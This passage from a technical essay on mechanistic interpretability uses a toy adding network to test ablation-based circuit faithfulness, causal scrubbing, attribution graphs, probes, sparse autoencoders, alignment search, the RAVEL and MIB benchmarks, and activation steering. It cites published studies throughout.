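| Value on the source (4, 4, 6), which is 8 | 11 |

Suppose the behaviour of interest is an output below 10. The behaviour survives zero ablation, so S seems dispensable, but it doesn't survive with either of the other values. The result also depends on the reference inputs. If the average covers only inputs with x + y = 3, or the source is (2, 1, 9), removing S changes nothing.

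Mean ablation and resampling (taking the value from another input) delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. An average over sentences from the task itself would still have contained the information that one name occurs twice.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices a researcher makes in any test of a circuit's faithfulness: the level of detail, whether to cut components or connections, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on its surroundings. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same six choices.

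Miller and colleagues then varied these choices for the GPT-2 circuit. Wang and colleagues had specified it as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the specified positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score, and averaging over more reference sentences raised it.

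The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before taking the percentage. Miller and colleagues got much higher figures when they took a percentage for each prompt and averaged those. Averaging first can hide large errors. For example, if we keep only h2 in the adding network and fix h1 at its mean, 1.8, the average output over all thousand inputs is 13.5, the same as the full network's, so the score is 100%. Yet (9, 9, 0) gives 19.8 instead of 18, and (0, 0, 9) gives 7.2 instead of 9. The GPT-2 circuit's average also hides large errors, with scores on some individual prompts in the tens of thousands of percent.

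Even when a model's program is known, its true circuit can depend on the type of ablation used to define it. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers compiled from written programs rather than trained. One program outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are x's. Its attention head uses one connection from the input only to get the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. The connection is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which removes the positions, but not under resampling, which preserves them. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the true one when they graded three automatic circuit finders that rely on resampling, and none matched it perfectly. All three perfectly matched the circuit defined by resampling.

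In causal abstraction, the replacement value is part of ω, the map that translates interventions. Changing the value leaves the three-variable algorithm the same but changes which intervention counts as setting the switch. A report that a circuit is 87% faithful is therefore incomplete without the replacement value. For example, Miller and colleagues had a model choose an athlete's sport from three options. Mean ablation of the whole model gave about 33% accuracy, which is chance. Resampling activations from an athlete in a different sport gave 0%, because those activations carried a wrong answer.

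Published circuits can also be larger than they need to be. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to several circuits and found two that approximated the model about as well after 20% of their connections were removed. Switching to finer components hasn't made scores steadier. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) built circuits from features instead of heads to study how models read ambiguous sentences. One circuit in the small model Pythia-70m had a faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 is a perfect match, while two circuits in a Gemma model scored 0.07 and 0.23. Adding more features moved the score towards 1, but slowly and nonlinearly.

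### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) attempts to test a whole explanation at once, including the roles of the components. The explanation consists of a small algorithm and a mapping between its variables and the model's components. The method makes every replacement that the explanation implies is harmless.

Take the explanation that the adding network computes S = X + Y and O = S + Z, with S in the coordinate a = 0.6h1 + 0.8h2 and a copy of Z in b = −0.8h1 + 0.6h2. (Redwood Research lets researchers rewrite the network into any equivalent form, so a and b can serve as components.) One run goes like this:

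1. Pick a reference input, say (1, 2, 3). Here S = 3 and Z = 3.
2. For a, draw a random input that also has S = 3, say (3, 0, 7). This gives a = 3.
3. For b, draw a random input that also has Z = 3, say (5, 5, 3). This gives b = 3.
4. For h3 and h4, which play no part in the explanation, draw any input at all, say (9, 1, 4). This gives h3 = 8 and h4 = 0.
5. Do the same one level up. To compute a, take x from some input with x = 3, y from some input with y = 0, and z from any input. Since z cancels out of a, its value is still 3.
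6. Compute the output from these parts. It is a + b + 0 × h3 + 2 × h4 = 6, as before.

The researcher repeats this many times and compares the average performance with the unmodified network's. If the explanation had placed S in h2 and Z in h1, the same draws would have given h1 = 3.6, h2 = 6.6 and an output of 8.52 instead of 6.

Scrubbing differs from an interchange intervention in which sources it allows. In the earlier worked swap, the source had S = 8, and both the algorithm and the network had to change their output to 11. In scrubbing, the source must have the same value of S as the reference, so the prediction is always that the output stays the same. Scrubbing uses the algorithm only to select inputs and never intervenes on it. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues describe scrubbing with the same three-variable algorithm they use for circuit analysis, except that the switch now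 indicates whether the network has been scrubbed.

They equate Redwood Research's score with the share of scrubbed runs whose output matches that of the unscrubbed run, but the original score compares average performance before and after scrubbing. Errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel, as they did when h2 stood in for the whole adding network.

Scrubbing is the stricter test in one respect. If component B feeds the output both directly and through component C, an ordinary intervention gives B one value, which travels along both routes. Scrubbing can give B its value from one input on the direct route and its value from another input on the route through C. This tests the network on combinations of values that ordinary swaps never create, but the number of routes can grow exponentially with depth.

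Redwood Research applied the method to its own explanations, which did only moderately well. The first covered how a small transformer checks whether parentheses balance. Broader versions of this explanation preserved 88% and 84% of the performance, and the full version preserved 72%. The second covered induction heads in a two-layer model. The standard account preserved 35%, and a version with several additions preserved 86%. These percentages show where the scrubbed model's loss falls between the original loss and the loss with shuffled labels, not the share of correct answers.

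Redwood Research also warns that an incomplete explanation can score too well. If it leaves out parts of the network that counteract a useful rule of thumb, the rule looks stronger than it is. Redwood's example is the negative name movers, and leaving them out may be why the smaller name circuit scored so close to the full model. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later commented under the post that its core contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to leave the field a few months afterwards. Another commenter replied that the method had worked decently on many toy models.

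### An explanation with too much detail

Scrubbing and interchange interventions can both fail to detect the same false claim. Suppose someone claims that the coordinate a stores the pair (X, Y) rather than the sum of x and y, and that the network adds the pair only when it computes the output. The claim is false, since a is 3 on both (1, 2) and (2, 1).

Scrubbing doesn't detect the error because it replaces a only with values from inputs that have the same x and y, which leaves a unchanged. Interchange interventions don't detect it either. In the worked swap, the algorithm receives the pair (4, 4), adds both numbers to the base's z of 3 and returns 11. The network also returns 11. The two agree on all million pairs of base and source, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

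The claim fails the strict definition because no value map can translate a = 3 into both pairs. The two practical tests miss the error because they compare only outputs, while the strict definition also compares the intermediate variables. Making that comparison on a real network requires writing down or training the value map, which interchange interventions do not need.

Extra detail even helps an explanation pass causal scrubbing, because the more a component is said to store, the fewer replacements the explanation allows. If every component is said to store the entire input, the only permitted replacement is the component's own value, and the explanation always passes. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method tests whether inputs that share a value of the variable are interchangeable for the component, which is a weaker claim than saying the component represents the variable.

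The strict definition rules out invented detail, but it too allows useless detail that the network holds and never uses. If the cell also contains h3 = x − y, for example, then a and h3 together determine x and y. The pair (x, y) then has a proper value map, and the algorithm that stores the pair becomes an exact abstraction, even though the output does not depend on h3.

### Do attribution graphs fit?

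Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a newer kind of circuit claim in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replace the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, trained to imitate those layers using more interpretable features. For each prompt, they then build an attribution graph, which traces how the features affect one another and the output. Anthropic has released an open-source library for making these graphs, and a group from five organisations, including Lindsey and Ameisen, has published replications and extensions.

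The transcoder only approximates the MLP layers, so the graph includes error nodes that supply whatever the transcoder misses on that prompt. The PyPI description of the open-source tool *circuit-tracer* lists error nodes alongside features and input tokens as sources of influence. According to rakaar's summary in *Paper of the Day*, the method also freezes the attention patterns and normalisation at their values on the prompt, which makes all interactions between features linear.

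Attribution graphs fit the framework, and they are far more detailed than an algorithm with a switch because each feature is its own variable. But it is hard to say which network they describe. With the error nodes included, the replacement model matches the original on the chosen prompt by construction, so that match is not evidence for the graph.

For example, we could replace the adding network's hidden layer with a feature for x and a feature for z but none for y. On (1, 2, 3), the error node supplies the missing 2, and the graph returns 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. If we keep the error node at 2 and change the input to (1, 5, 3), the graph still returns 6, but the network returns 9.

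Evidence about the original network has to come from interventions. The open-source tool lets users set features to arbitrary values and observe how the model's output changes. In the toy case, raising the x feature from 1 to 4 should raise the output from 6 to 9. Adding 1.8 to h1 and 2.4 to h2 makes the corresponding change in the network, and the output does rise to 9. This result supports the link from x to the output but can't reveal that y is missing, because there is no y feature to change. If much of the influence in a graph runs through error nodes, that part of the computation remains unexplained, however well the graph's features do in intervention tests.

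Under the graded condition, such a check scores the graph as an approximate abstraction of the original model, with all the tested interventions on a single prompt. These aren't interchange interventions, since the user may pick any value. A graph that passes is a good guide to what changing a feature will do on this prompt. Testing whether the model works the same way on other prompts takes more graphs and more interventions.

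Freezing attention also hides part of the mechanism. In the name task, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. A graph that holds attention fixed can show how "Mary" reaches the output once the name movers attend to it, but not why they attend to "Mary" instead of "John".

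## Do probes and sparse dictionaries find the network's own variables?

Before building an attribution graph, researchers must choose which directions in activation space to treat as variables. They can train a classifier to read a concept off the activations, find the directions along which activations vary most, learn a large dictionary of directions that represents each input with only a few of them, or search for a direction along which swapping values between inputs has the effect that an algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues treat all of these methods as ways of choosing a coordinate change.

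A researcher can re-describe the adding network's hidden layer using any invertible change of coordinates and still get the same outputs, because she can always translate back. Choosing coordinates therefore doesn't test whether they mean anything. She makes a claim about the network only when she aligns a coordinate with a variable of an algorithm, and she tests that claim by swapping the coordinate's value between inputs.

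### Reading a concept off the activations

A probe is a small model trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes weighted sums of these activations. Geiger and colleagues turn a linear probe into a coordinate change. The directions of its weights become the first coordinates, and directions at right angles to these become the rest. If the algorithm has a variable for the concept, the researcher aligns that variable with the first coordinates.

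In the adding network, a probe with a weight of 1 on h3 reads x − y perfectly on all thousand inputs. But swapping h3 never changes the output, so the network represents x − y but does not use it to compute the output.

A probe can also find a quantity that the network does use but get its direction wrong. Probe A puts the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) on the four hidden neurons, and probe B puts (0.6, 0.8, 0, 1) on them. Both read x + y perfectly, because h4 is zero on every input. On the worked pair, with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 4, 6), a swap along A's direction gives 11, as the algorithm predicts, but a swap along B's direction gives 13.5. B's direction points partly along h4, so the swap writes 2.5 into that neuron, and the output multiplies it by 2. Over all million pairs, swaps along B's direction match the algorithm only 6.7% of the time, when the base and the source already have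 the same x + y.

A training penalty on large weights would remove B's useless weight on h4, which is enough here because the adding network stores s and z at right angles. When a network stores two quantities along directions that are not at right angles, the direction that reads one of them cleanly differs from the direction along which that quantity changes the layer's activations, so swaps along a perfectly accurate probe can still go wrong.

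### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

A flexible probe can also mislead. The adding network's h1, h2 and h3 together determine all three digits, so a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to read from them whether x times y is greater than 20, which the network never computes. Geiger and colleagues note that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures only how much information the activations carry about a concept, while a restricted probe measures how easy that information is to use.

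Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns. Their probes used the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model, to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising them word by word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

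A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units was about as accurate on real tags (97.3%) but scored 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed accuracy on real tags (97.2%). Dropout, the most popular way of regularizing such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

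Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the identity of each word easier to read, which helps a probe that memorises.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the real tag of a word such as "love" depends on the sentence, while its random tag never changes. A control task is therefore best solved by pure memorisation and hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested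 the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations cannot encode random labels, and that the probe must therefore have learned them by itself.

Researchers still use this kind of control, adapting it to the shortcut they suspect a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when patched in. Patches from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

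None of these controls tests whether the network uses the information the probe decodes. The probe that decodes x − y from h3 is as simple as a probe can be and could not memorise arbitrary labels, so it would pass a control-task check.

### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure tries to supply the missing causal test by removing the information that a probe relies on and observing whether the network's behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erased properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and measured how well the model still predicted words. It found that high probe accuracy did not mean that the model used the property to predict words.

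Erasure correctly shows that the adding network does not use x − y, since setting h3 to zero changes no output. For S, the result depends on which probe's direction is erased. On the input (1, 2, 3), removing the component along probe A's direction leaves an output of 3, as zero ablation of S did earlier, but removing the component along probe B's direction leaves 1.5. After the second erasure, B can no longer read anything, but the concept remains, because A still reads exactly half of x + y from the same activations on every input (1.5 here).

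One remedy is a relaxed linear adversarial probe, which chooses the directions to remove by training against a classifier that learns to recover the concept from what remains. This addresses leftover information that a linear classifier can find, but it does not show that the removed directions held only the concept.

Geiger and colleagues describe erasure with the same kind of switch they use for circuits. The researcher has to name an ability in advance, and when the switch is on, the network should lose that ability and keep all its others. The test therefore has the same limitation as a circuit test. In the adding network, erasing x + y reduces the output to z, and erasing the total x + y + z from the hidden layer reduces it to 0, so both would count as evidence that the network uses the erased quantity.

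### Directions of greatest variation

Unlike probes, principal component analysis needs no labelled examples of the concept. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the previous ones, until it has as many directions as neurons. Together these directions form a rotation, so they fit the framework exactly. Researchers have used principal components to find directions related to gender, sentiment and truthfulness.

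How much a quantity varies is weak evidence of whether the network uses it. Across the adding network's thousand inputs, x + y and x − y each have a variance of 16.5 and z has 8.25, so the idle quantity x − y ties with S for first place. Because of the tie, any two perpendicular directions in the plane of x + y and x − y are equally good principal components, and one such pair of directions gives x and y separately. Swapping the x direction on the worked pair of inputs changes x from 1 to 4 and gives an output of 9. That is the right output for an algorithm in which the hidden layer holds a copy of X, but S is no longer one of the coordinates. The researcher would still have to use swaps to find out which components matter and what they stand for.

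### Sparse autoencoders

A rotation can't provide more coordinates than there are neurons, whereas many researchers suspect that networks represent far more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a pair of small networks trained to express activations in a much longer list of features. The encoder turns an activation vector into feature values, most of which are zero on any given input. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by its value. Training minimises

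**size of the reconstruction error + λ × sum of the absolute feature values**

over many inputs, where λ sets how strongly the training favours sparsity. No algorithm and no labels enter the loss.

Geiger and colleagues say that a sparse autoencoder's encoder and decoder can serve as an invertible coordinate change if reconstruction is perfect. They say it never is in practice, so the autoencoder only approximately translates the network. Even perfect reconstruction does not guarantee that the features behave like variables, as the adding network shows.

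Consider a dictionary for the two coordinates s and z with three directions: one for s, one for z, and one halfway between them, scaled to length 1. Call the third the sum feature. Assume an ideal encoder that always finds the code with the smallest total. On the base, where s and z are both 3, it uses only the sum feature, with a value of 4.24. On the source, where s = 8 and z = 6, it uses the sum feature at 8.49 for the part that s and z share and adds 2 on the feature for s. Both codes rebuild the activations perfectly. The swaps give:

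| Features taken from the source | s and z after decoding | Output |
|---|---|---|
| s | 5 and 3 | 8 |
| sum | 6 and 6 | 12 |
| s and sum | 8 and 6 | 14 |

The feature for z is 0 on both inputs, so including it changes nothing. No subset of features gives 11, the value the algorithm predicts. Across all million pairs, the best subset agrees with the algorithm 10.4% of the time, while the plain direction for s agrees every time.

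A dictionary with only the directions for s and z would pass, so dictionary features can be variables. But the training loss is lower for the dictionary with three directions, which fails. Both dictionaries give perfect reconstruction, but the feature values, averaged over the thousand inputs, add up to 13.5 with two directions and 11.15 with three.

This example relies partly on the ideal encoder, because a standard one-layer encoder cannot compute which part two numbers share. But a standard encoder can have the same problem. It can easily compute the features ReLU(s − z), ReLU(z − s) and s + z, from which a suitable decoder can rebuild s and z perfectly. Swapping any subset of these features on the worked pair gives 6 or 14.

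The underlying problem is that three features describe a two-dimensional layer. The encoder produces only a small subset of the possible codes, and the features for s and z are never both active in them. On (1, 1, 5), for example, the feature for s is 0, the feature for z is 3 and the sum feature is 2.83. If we set the feature for s to 2, its value on the source (4, 4, 6), the decoder returns s = 4 and z = 5. But the encoder would give that activation a code in which the feature for s is 0 and the feature for z is 1. It would not produce the altered code for any state of the network.

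This breaks Geiger and colleagues' rule that interventions on different features must give the same result in either order, and that a later intervention on the same feature must override an earlier one. If we start again from (1, 1, 5) and re-encode before each intervention, setting the feature for s to 2 and then the feature for z to 3 gives an output of 11, but the opposite order gives 9. Perfect reconstruction makes the translation invertible only for codes that the encoder produces, and interventions produce codes outside that set.

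### Searching with the algorithm in hand

Distributed alignment search uses the intended test as its training objective. The researcher writes down an algorithm and assigns each of its variables a few coordinates of a randomly initialized rotation. At each training step, she draws one base input, plus a source input for each variable to be swapped. She makes the swaps in both the rotated coordinates and the algorithm, then adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch between the network's output and the algorithm's.

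For a language model, the mismatch is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the algorithm's answer. The full rotation matrix takes a lot of computation, so *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained only the few directions assigned to the variable.

A single pair of inputs would not be enough to find S, because two directions in the plane of h1 and h2 give 11 on the worked pair. The correct direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the other is (13, −16) scaled to length 1. They give different results on the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (1, 2, 6), which differ only in z. Since S is the same on both inputs, the algorithm leaves the output at 6. So does the correct direction, but the other one gives 9.53. Training over many pairs rules out the wrong direction.

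Supervision by the algorithm therefore avoids the other methods' errors. The loss would penalise probe B's direction, the idle x − y and the sum feature, because each gives wrong outputs when swapped. Supervision doesn't select the algorithm, since the search can succeed just as completely for the rival algorithm that adds y and z first. It tests whether some direction can serve as a given variable, and a search with enough freedom may find one too easily.

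Differential binary masking trains an on-off mask to select which coordinates to swap from a fixed set, such as neurons, principal components or dictionary features. Training uses the same kind of interventions, but the method cannot create new coordinates.

### RAVEL: separating the facts about a city

The *RAVEL* benchmark compared these methods on the same scale. Huang and colleagues collected cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes, and tested whether each method could find a feature for one attribute that did not affect the others. They ran the tests on Llama 2 7B, an open language model from 2023.

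Suppose a method proposes a feature for a city's continent. The researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and sets the feature to the value it has on "Tokyo is a large city". The model should now answer "Asia". After the same swap on "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the chosen attribute as intended, and the Iso score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. The final score is their average.

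Each method needed a coordinate change and a choice of coordinates. For principal components and sparse autoencoders, Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute and kept the coordinates with the most weight. They trained their autoencoders on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity, with 16,384 features for a layer of 4,096 neurons. The table gives each method's best-layer score on entities or prompt templates held out from training.

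| Method | Supervision | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | None | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | None | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | Interventions | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Distributed alignment search | Interventions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| The same, also trained to leave other attributes alone | Interventions | 60.1 | 65.6 |

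A swap with no effect would have a Cause score near 0 and an Iso score near 100, for an average of about 50. Principal components and sparse autoencoders scored below that average, and the adversarial probe and the mask over neurons scored close to it. Only the methods that used interventions to search for new directions scored clearly above it.

The last row also suggests that the training loss should penalize changes to attributes other than the chosen one. Ordinary alignment search learned to change the chosen attribute without this penalty, and adding it raised the score by 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 on new prompts. Swapping more coordinates generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score, the same trade-off as swapping both h1 and h2 in the adding network.

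All five supervised methods could separate language from continent, but they struggled to separate country from language and latitude from longitude. Their shared difficulty makes it more likely that the model itself entangles these attributes, though the tests covered only the last token of the entity's name. Separation improved with depth. For the country feature, the Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

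The comparison was not quite fair to dictionaries. The classifier chose dictionary features for their correlation with an attribute, while the masks and alignment search chose features for their causal effect. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that swapping through a dictionary damages the activation whenever the reconstruction is imperfect.

### MIB: the same supervision for every kind of coordinate

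Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) removed the first of these handicaps in their benchmark, *MIB*. They trained masks over neurons, principal components and features from publicly available sparse autoencoders, using the same interventions and algorithm for all three. They scored the results by interchange intervention accuracy on most tasks, using only examples that the model answered correctly without intervention.

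The researchers wrote a small algorithm for each task. For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Both the position and the letters differ between base and source, so swapping each variable should produce a different output. Swapping the position should produce the base's letter at the source's position, and swapping the answer letter should produce the source's letter. For two-digit addition, the algorithm has a variable for the carried one. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, the source carries nothing, so swapping that variable should change the output from 42 to 32.

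The scores for Llama 3.1 8B show the general pattern. Each is an average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Coordinates swapped | Answer position | Carried one | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |
| Neurons, chosen by mask | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Principal components, chosen by mask | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| Dictionary features, chosen by mask | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
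| Distributed alignment search | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |

Alignment search performed best, as Mueller and colleagues expected, since it alone could learn new directions for each variable. They present it as an upper limit for methods that learn features without supervision. Comparing neurons with dictionary features is more informative, because both had the same training signal. On average, dictionary features did no better than neurons in any of the tasks where both were tested. Mueller and colleagues note that this agrees with AxBench, a steering benchmark on which sparse autoencoders also did poorly against simple methods.

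They also describe masks over dictionary features as the worst method apart from swapping the whole vector, but their scores don't fully support that. Principal components scored lower than dictionary features on the city questions for both models tested, and on most of the multiple-choice variables.

Some of the high scores mean little. When the variable was the answer itself, swapping the whole vector at the best layer scored 100% for two of the three models on the multiple-choice questions, because late in the network that swap copies the source's answer. The adding network's variable P = X + Y + Z passed for the same reason. In the city test, half the prompts ask about an attribute that the swap should not change, so an intervention that did nothing would score about 50%, and several methods scored close to that for the country attribute.

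The methods did not find every variable. For the carried 1, no method beat chance in Gemma 2 2B, and even alignment search was right only 65% of the time at Llama's best layer. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may represent it in a way that no rotation can isolate. A failed search can't show which explanation is right, or rule out that the search itself was poor.

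The benchmark also includes the two-name task in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues tried to separate two signals carried by the four S-inhibition heads, the position and the identity of the repeated name. For this task, the score is the error in predicting the logit difference, so lower is better. Assigning whole heads to each signal gave errors of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for identity, and alignment search reduced them to 2.20 and 2.08.

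Later in 2025, a shared task invited outside teams to beat these baselines. One team entered the part on causal variables, with two methods that extend alignment search by passing features through non-linear functions during training. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score for country in Llama rose from 58 to 70, and the score for continent from 75 to 84 with the simpler method. The score for the carried one did not improve, at 53 compared with 54 for alignment search. Arad and colleagues warn that expressive methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, an objection long made to powerful probes. The simpler method did about as well as the more expressive one, which is mildly reassuring.

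### Do dictionary features do what their labels suggest?

*MIB* tested dictionary features against variables that the researchers had named beforehand. Most users of sparse autoencoders instead label a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, and then intervene on it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) stresses that evidence from activations does not establish a causal contribution. It repeats each intervention across many contexts and looks for structure in the effects, since a feature may have a coherent effect without always pushing the output towards the same words.

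A feature also has two directions that need not agree. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats each feature as a pair, in which the encoder's weights determine when it activates and the decoder's direction determines what it writes back. Researchers usually identify a feature with the decoder's direction alone, which leaves out the encoder's role.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a toy network whose true features are known, then matched each learned direction to the true feature it most resembled. One autoencoder, which keeps only the four largest feature values on each input, achieved a matching precision of 1.00. But a perfect match does not show that the encoder ever activates that feature when the true one is present. The matching also ignores sign, so it counts a direction opposite to the true feature as a success,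 even though steering with it would push the network the wrong way. The paper therefore also tests each match by intervention. It presents an input with a single true feature, sets the matching dictionary feature to zero, and compares the drop in the intended output with the average change in the other outputs.

Strength of association is also an unreliable guide. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the change in output that a fitted linear probe would predict for a feature with the change produced by intervening along the feature's direction. A larger predicted change need not mean a larger effect under intervention. The two can even have opposite signs, as they do for h1 in the adding network. Across the thousand inputs, the best-fitting line rises by 0.29 for each unit of h1, because inputs with a larger x + y tend to have both a larger h1 and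 a larger total. Yet raising h1 by 1 while holding everything else fixed lowers the output by 0.2.

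## Does steering a network show how it works?

Adding a fixed amount to an activation, as in that last test on h1, is the basic operation of activation steering. Researchers use it to push a language model's text towards a property, such as politeness, without retraining the model or changing the prompt. At one layer, often at every token, they replace the activation vector h with

**h + αv**

where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. Unlike a swap, steering needs no source input and no algorithm, and α can be any size.

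### Where the vectors come from

The most common steering vector is a difference of means, the average activation on examples that have a property minus the average on examples that lack it. Suppose the property is "the total is at least 14", which is true of exactly half of the adding network's thousand inputs. The difference of means is then (1.08, 5.94, 0, 0), and adding it to the activations raises every output by 8.1. On (1, 2, 3) the output goes from 6 to 14.1, so the steering works. But the vector moves s by 5.4 and z by 2.7, because both tend to be larger when the total is large, so it doesn't match any single variable of S = X + Y, O = S + Z.

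A researcher can also use a probe's weights as the steering vector. Probe B reads x + y perfectly but is a poor choice. Adding 5 times its weights raises the output by 15 instead of 5, because its weight on h4 contributes the other 10.

With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher picks a feature whose label matches the property, then adds its decoder direction or fixes the feature at a high value. A fourth option is to train the vector itself so that the steered model gives higher probability to example responses that have the property.

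### A different set of interventions

Geiger and colleagues fit steering into causal abstraction by having ω, the map that translates interventions, cover steering interventions instead of interchange interventions. In the adding network, ω can translate "add k to the coordinate a" into changing the algorithm's S = X + Y to S = X + Y + k. The two final states must still match.

On the input (1, 2, 3), adding 5 along the direction of s changes the output to 11, the same as setting S to 8. Adding 50 gives 56, which matches S = 53. No two digits add up to 53, so the researcher has to decide whether S may take that value. If she allows it, the match is exact, but only for a state that the network never enters when it adds digits.

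Steering works just as well in other places. Adding 1 to h2 raises every output by 1.4, although h2 is not a variable of the algorithm. Adding to h4, which is always zero, also works. Each vector below adds exactly 5 to the output on all thousand inputs. The last column shows the result of instead swapping in the value from (4, 4, 6) at the same place. The algorithm predicts 11 for a swap of S.

| Steering vector | Steered output on (1, 2, 3) | Output after a swap at the same place |
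|---|---|---|
| 5 along the direction of s | 11 | 11 |
| 5 along the direction of z | 11 | 9 |
| 3.57 on h2 | 11 | 14.12 |
| 2.5 on h4 | 11 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that success at interchange interventions implies an ability to control the network, but that the ability to control it doesn't imply success at interchange interventions. Their example is h4, an activation that has the same value for every input. Steering can exploit h4, but an interchange intervention on it never has any effect because it swaps in the same value. They write that an analysis that doesn't define ω on interchange interventions "will fail to uncover how the network reasons", though it may show how to control it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same distinction, calling a steering vector a control handle, which need not be a variable in the model's own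 computation.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) is more hopeful about steering. It argues that changing a causal feature should change behaviour predictably, so steering tests whether an explanation has found a real mechanism. In the adding network, this test refutes any claim that the output depends on h3, but it cannot refute a claim about h4, which passes the test even though it carries no information.

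### Many vectors, one behaviour

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that the pattern in the table is general. For small changes, steering moves a network's logits by roughly αJv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each logit is to each neuron in the steered layer. If J maps some nonzero vector to zero, adding that vector to v doesn't change the output, so infinitely many vectors steer identically. In the adding network, J is the row of output weights (−0.2, 1.4, 0, 2), and any v whose sum under these weights is 5 could be added to the table.

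The proof holds in that case because J is the same on every input. In a language model, J changes with the prompt, so the proof needs vectors that J maps to zero on every prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested five traits, including sentiment and formality, in two language models. They built a difference-of-means vector for each trait, added random vectors at right angles to it, and had classifiers score the resulting text. On average, the scores moved by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which is negligible by convention. For sentiment in Llama, a vector from principal components pointed largely away from the difference of means (cosine similarity −0.54), but the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

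This evidence is weaker than it looks. Adding an orthogonal vector of the same length moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as steering had, so J does not map these vectors to zero. They changed the output in ways the classifiers didn't detect. Two vectors would also count as equivalent if both barely affected a classifier, and this may be the explanation when they point in nearly opposite directions.

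Some evidence points the other way. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied vectors trained to improve a model's reasoning. It then trained two replacements that had to be at right angles to the original, and neither matched its performance. In the adding network such replacements are easy to find, since the direction of z is at right angles to the direction of s and steers equally well. In a real model, the range of directions that steer equally well probably depends on how demanding the behaviour is.

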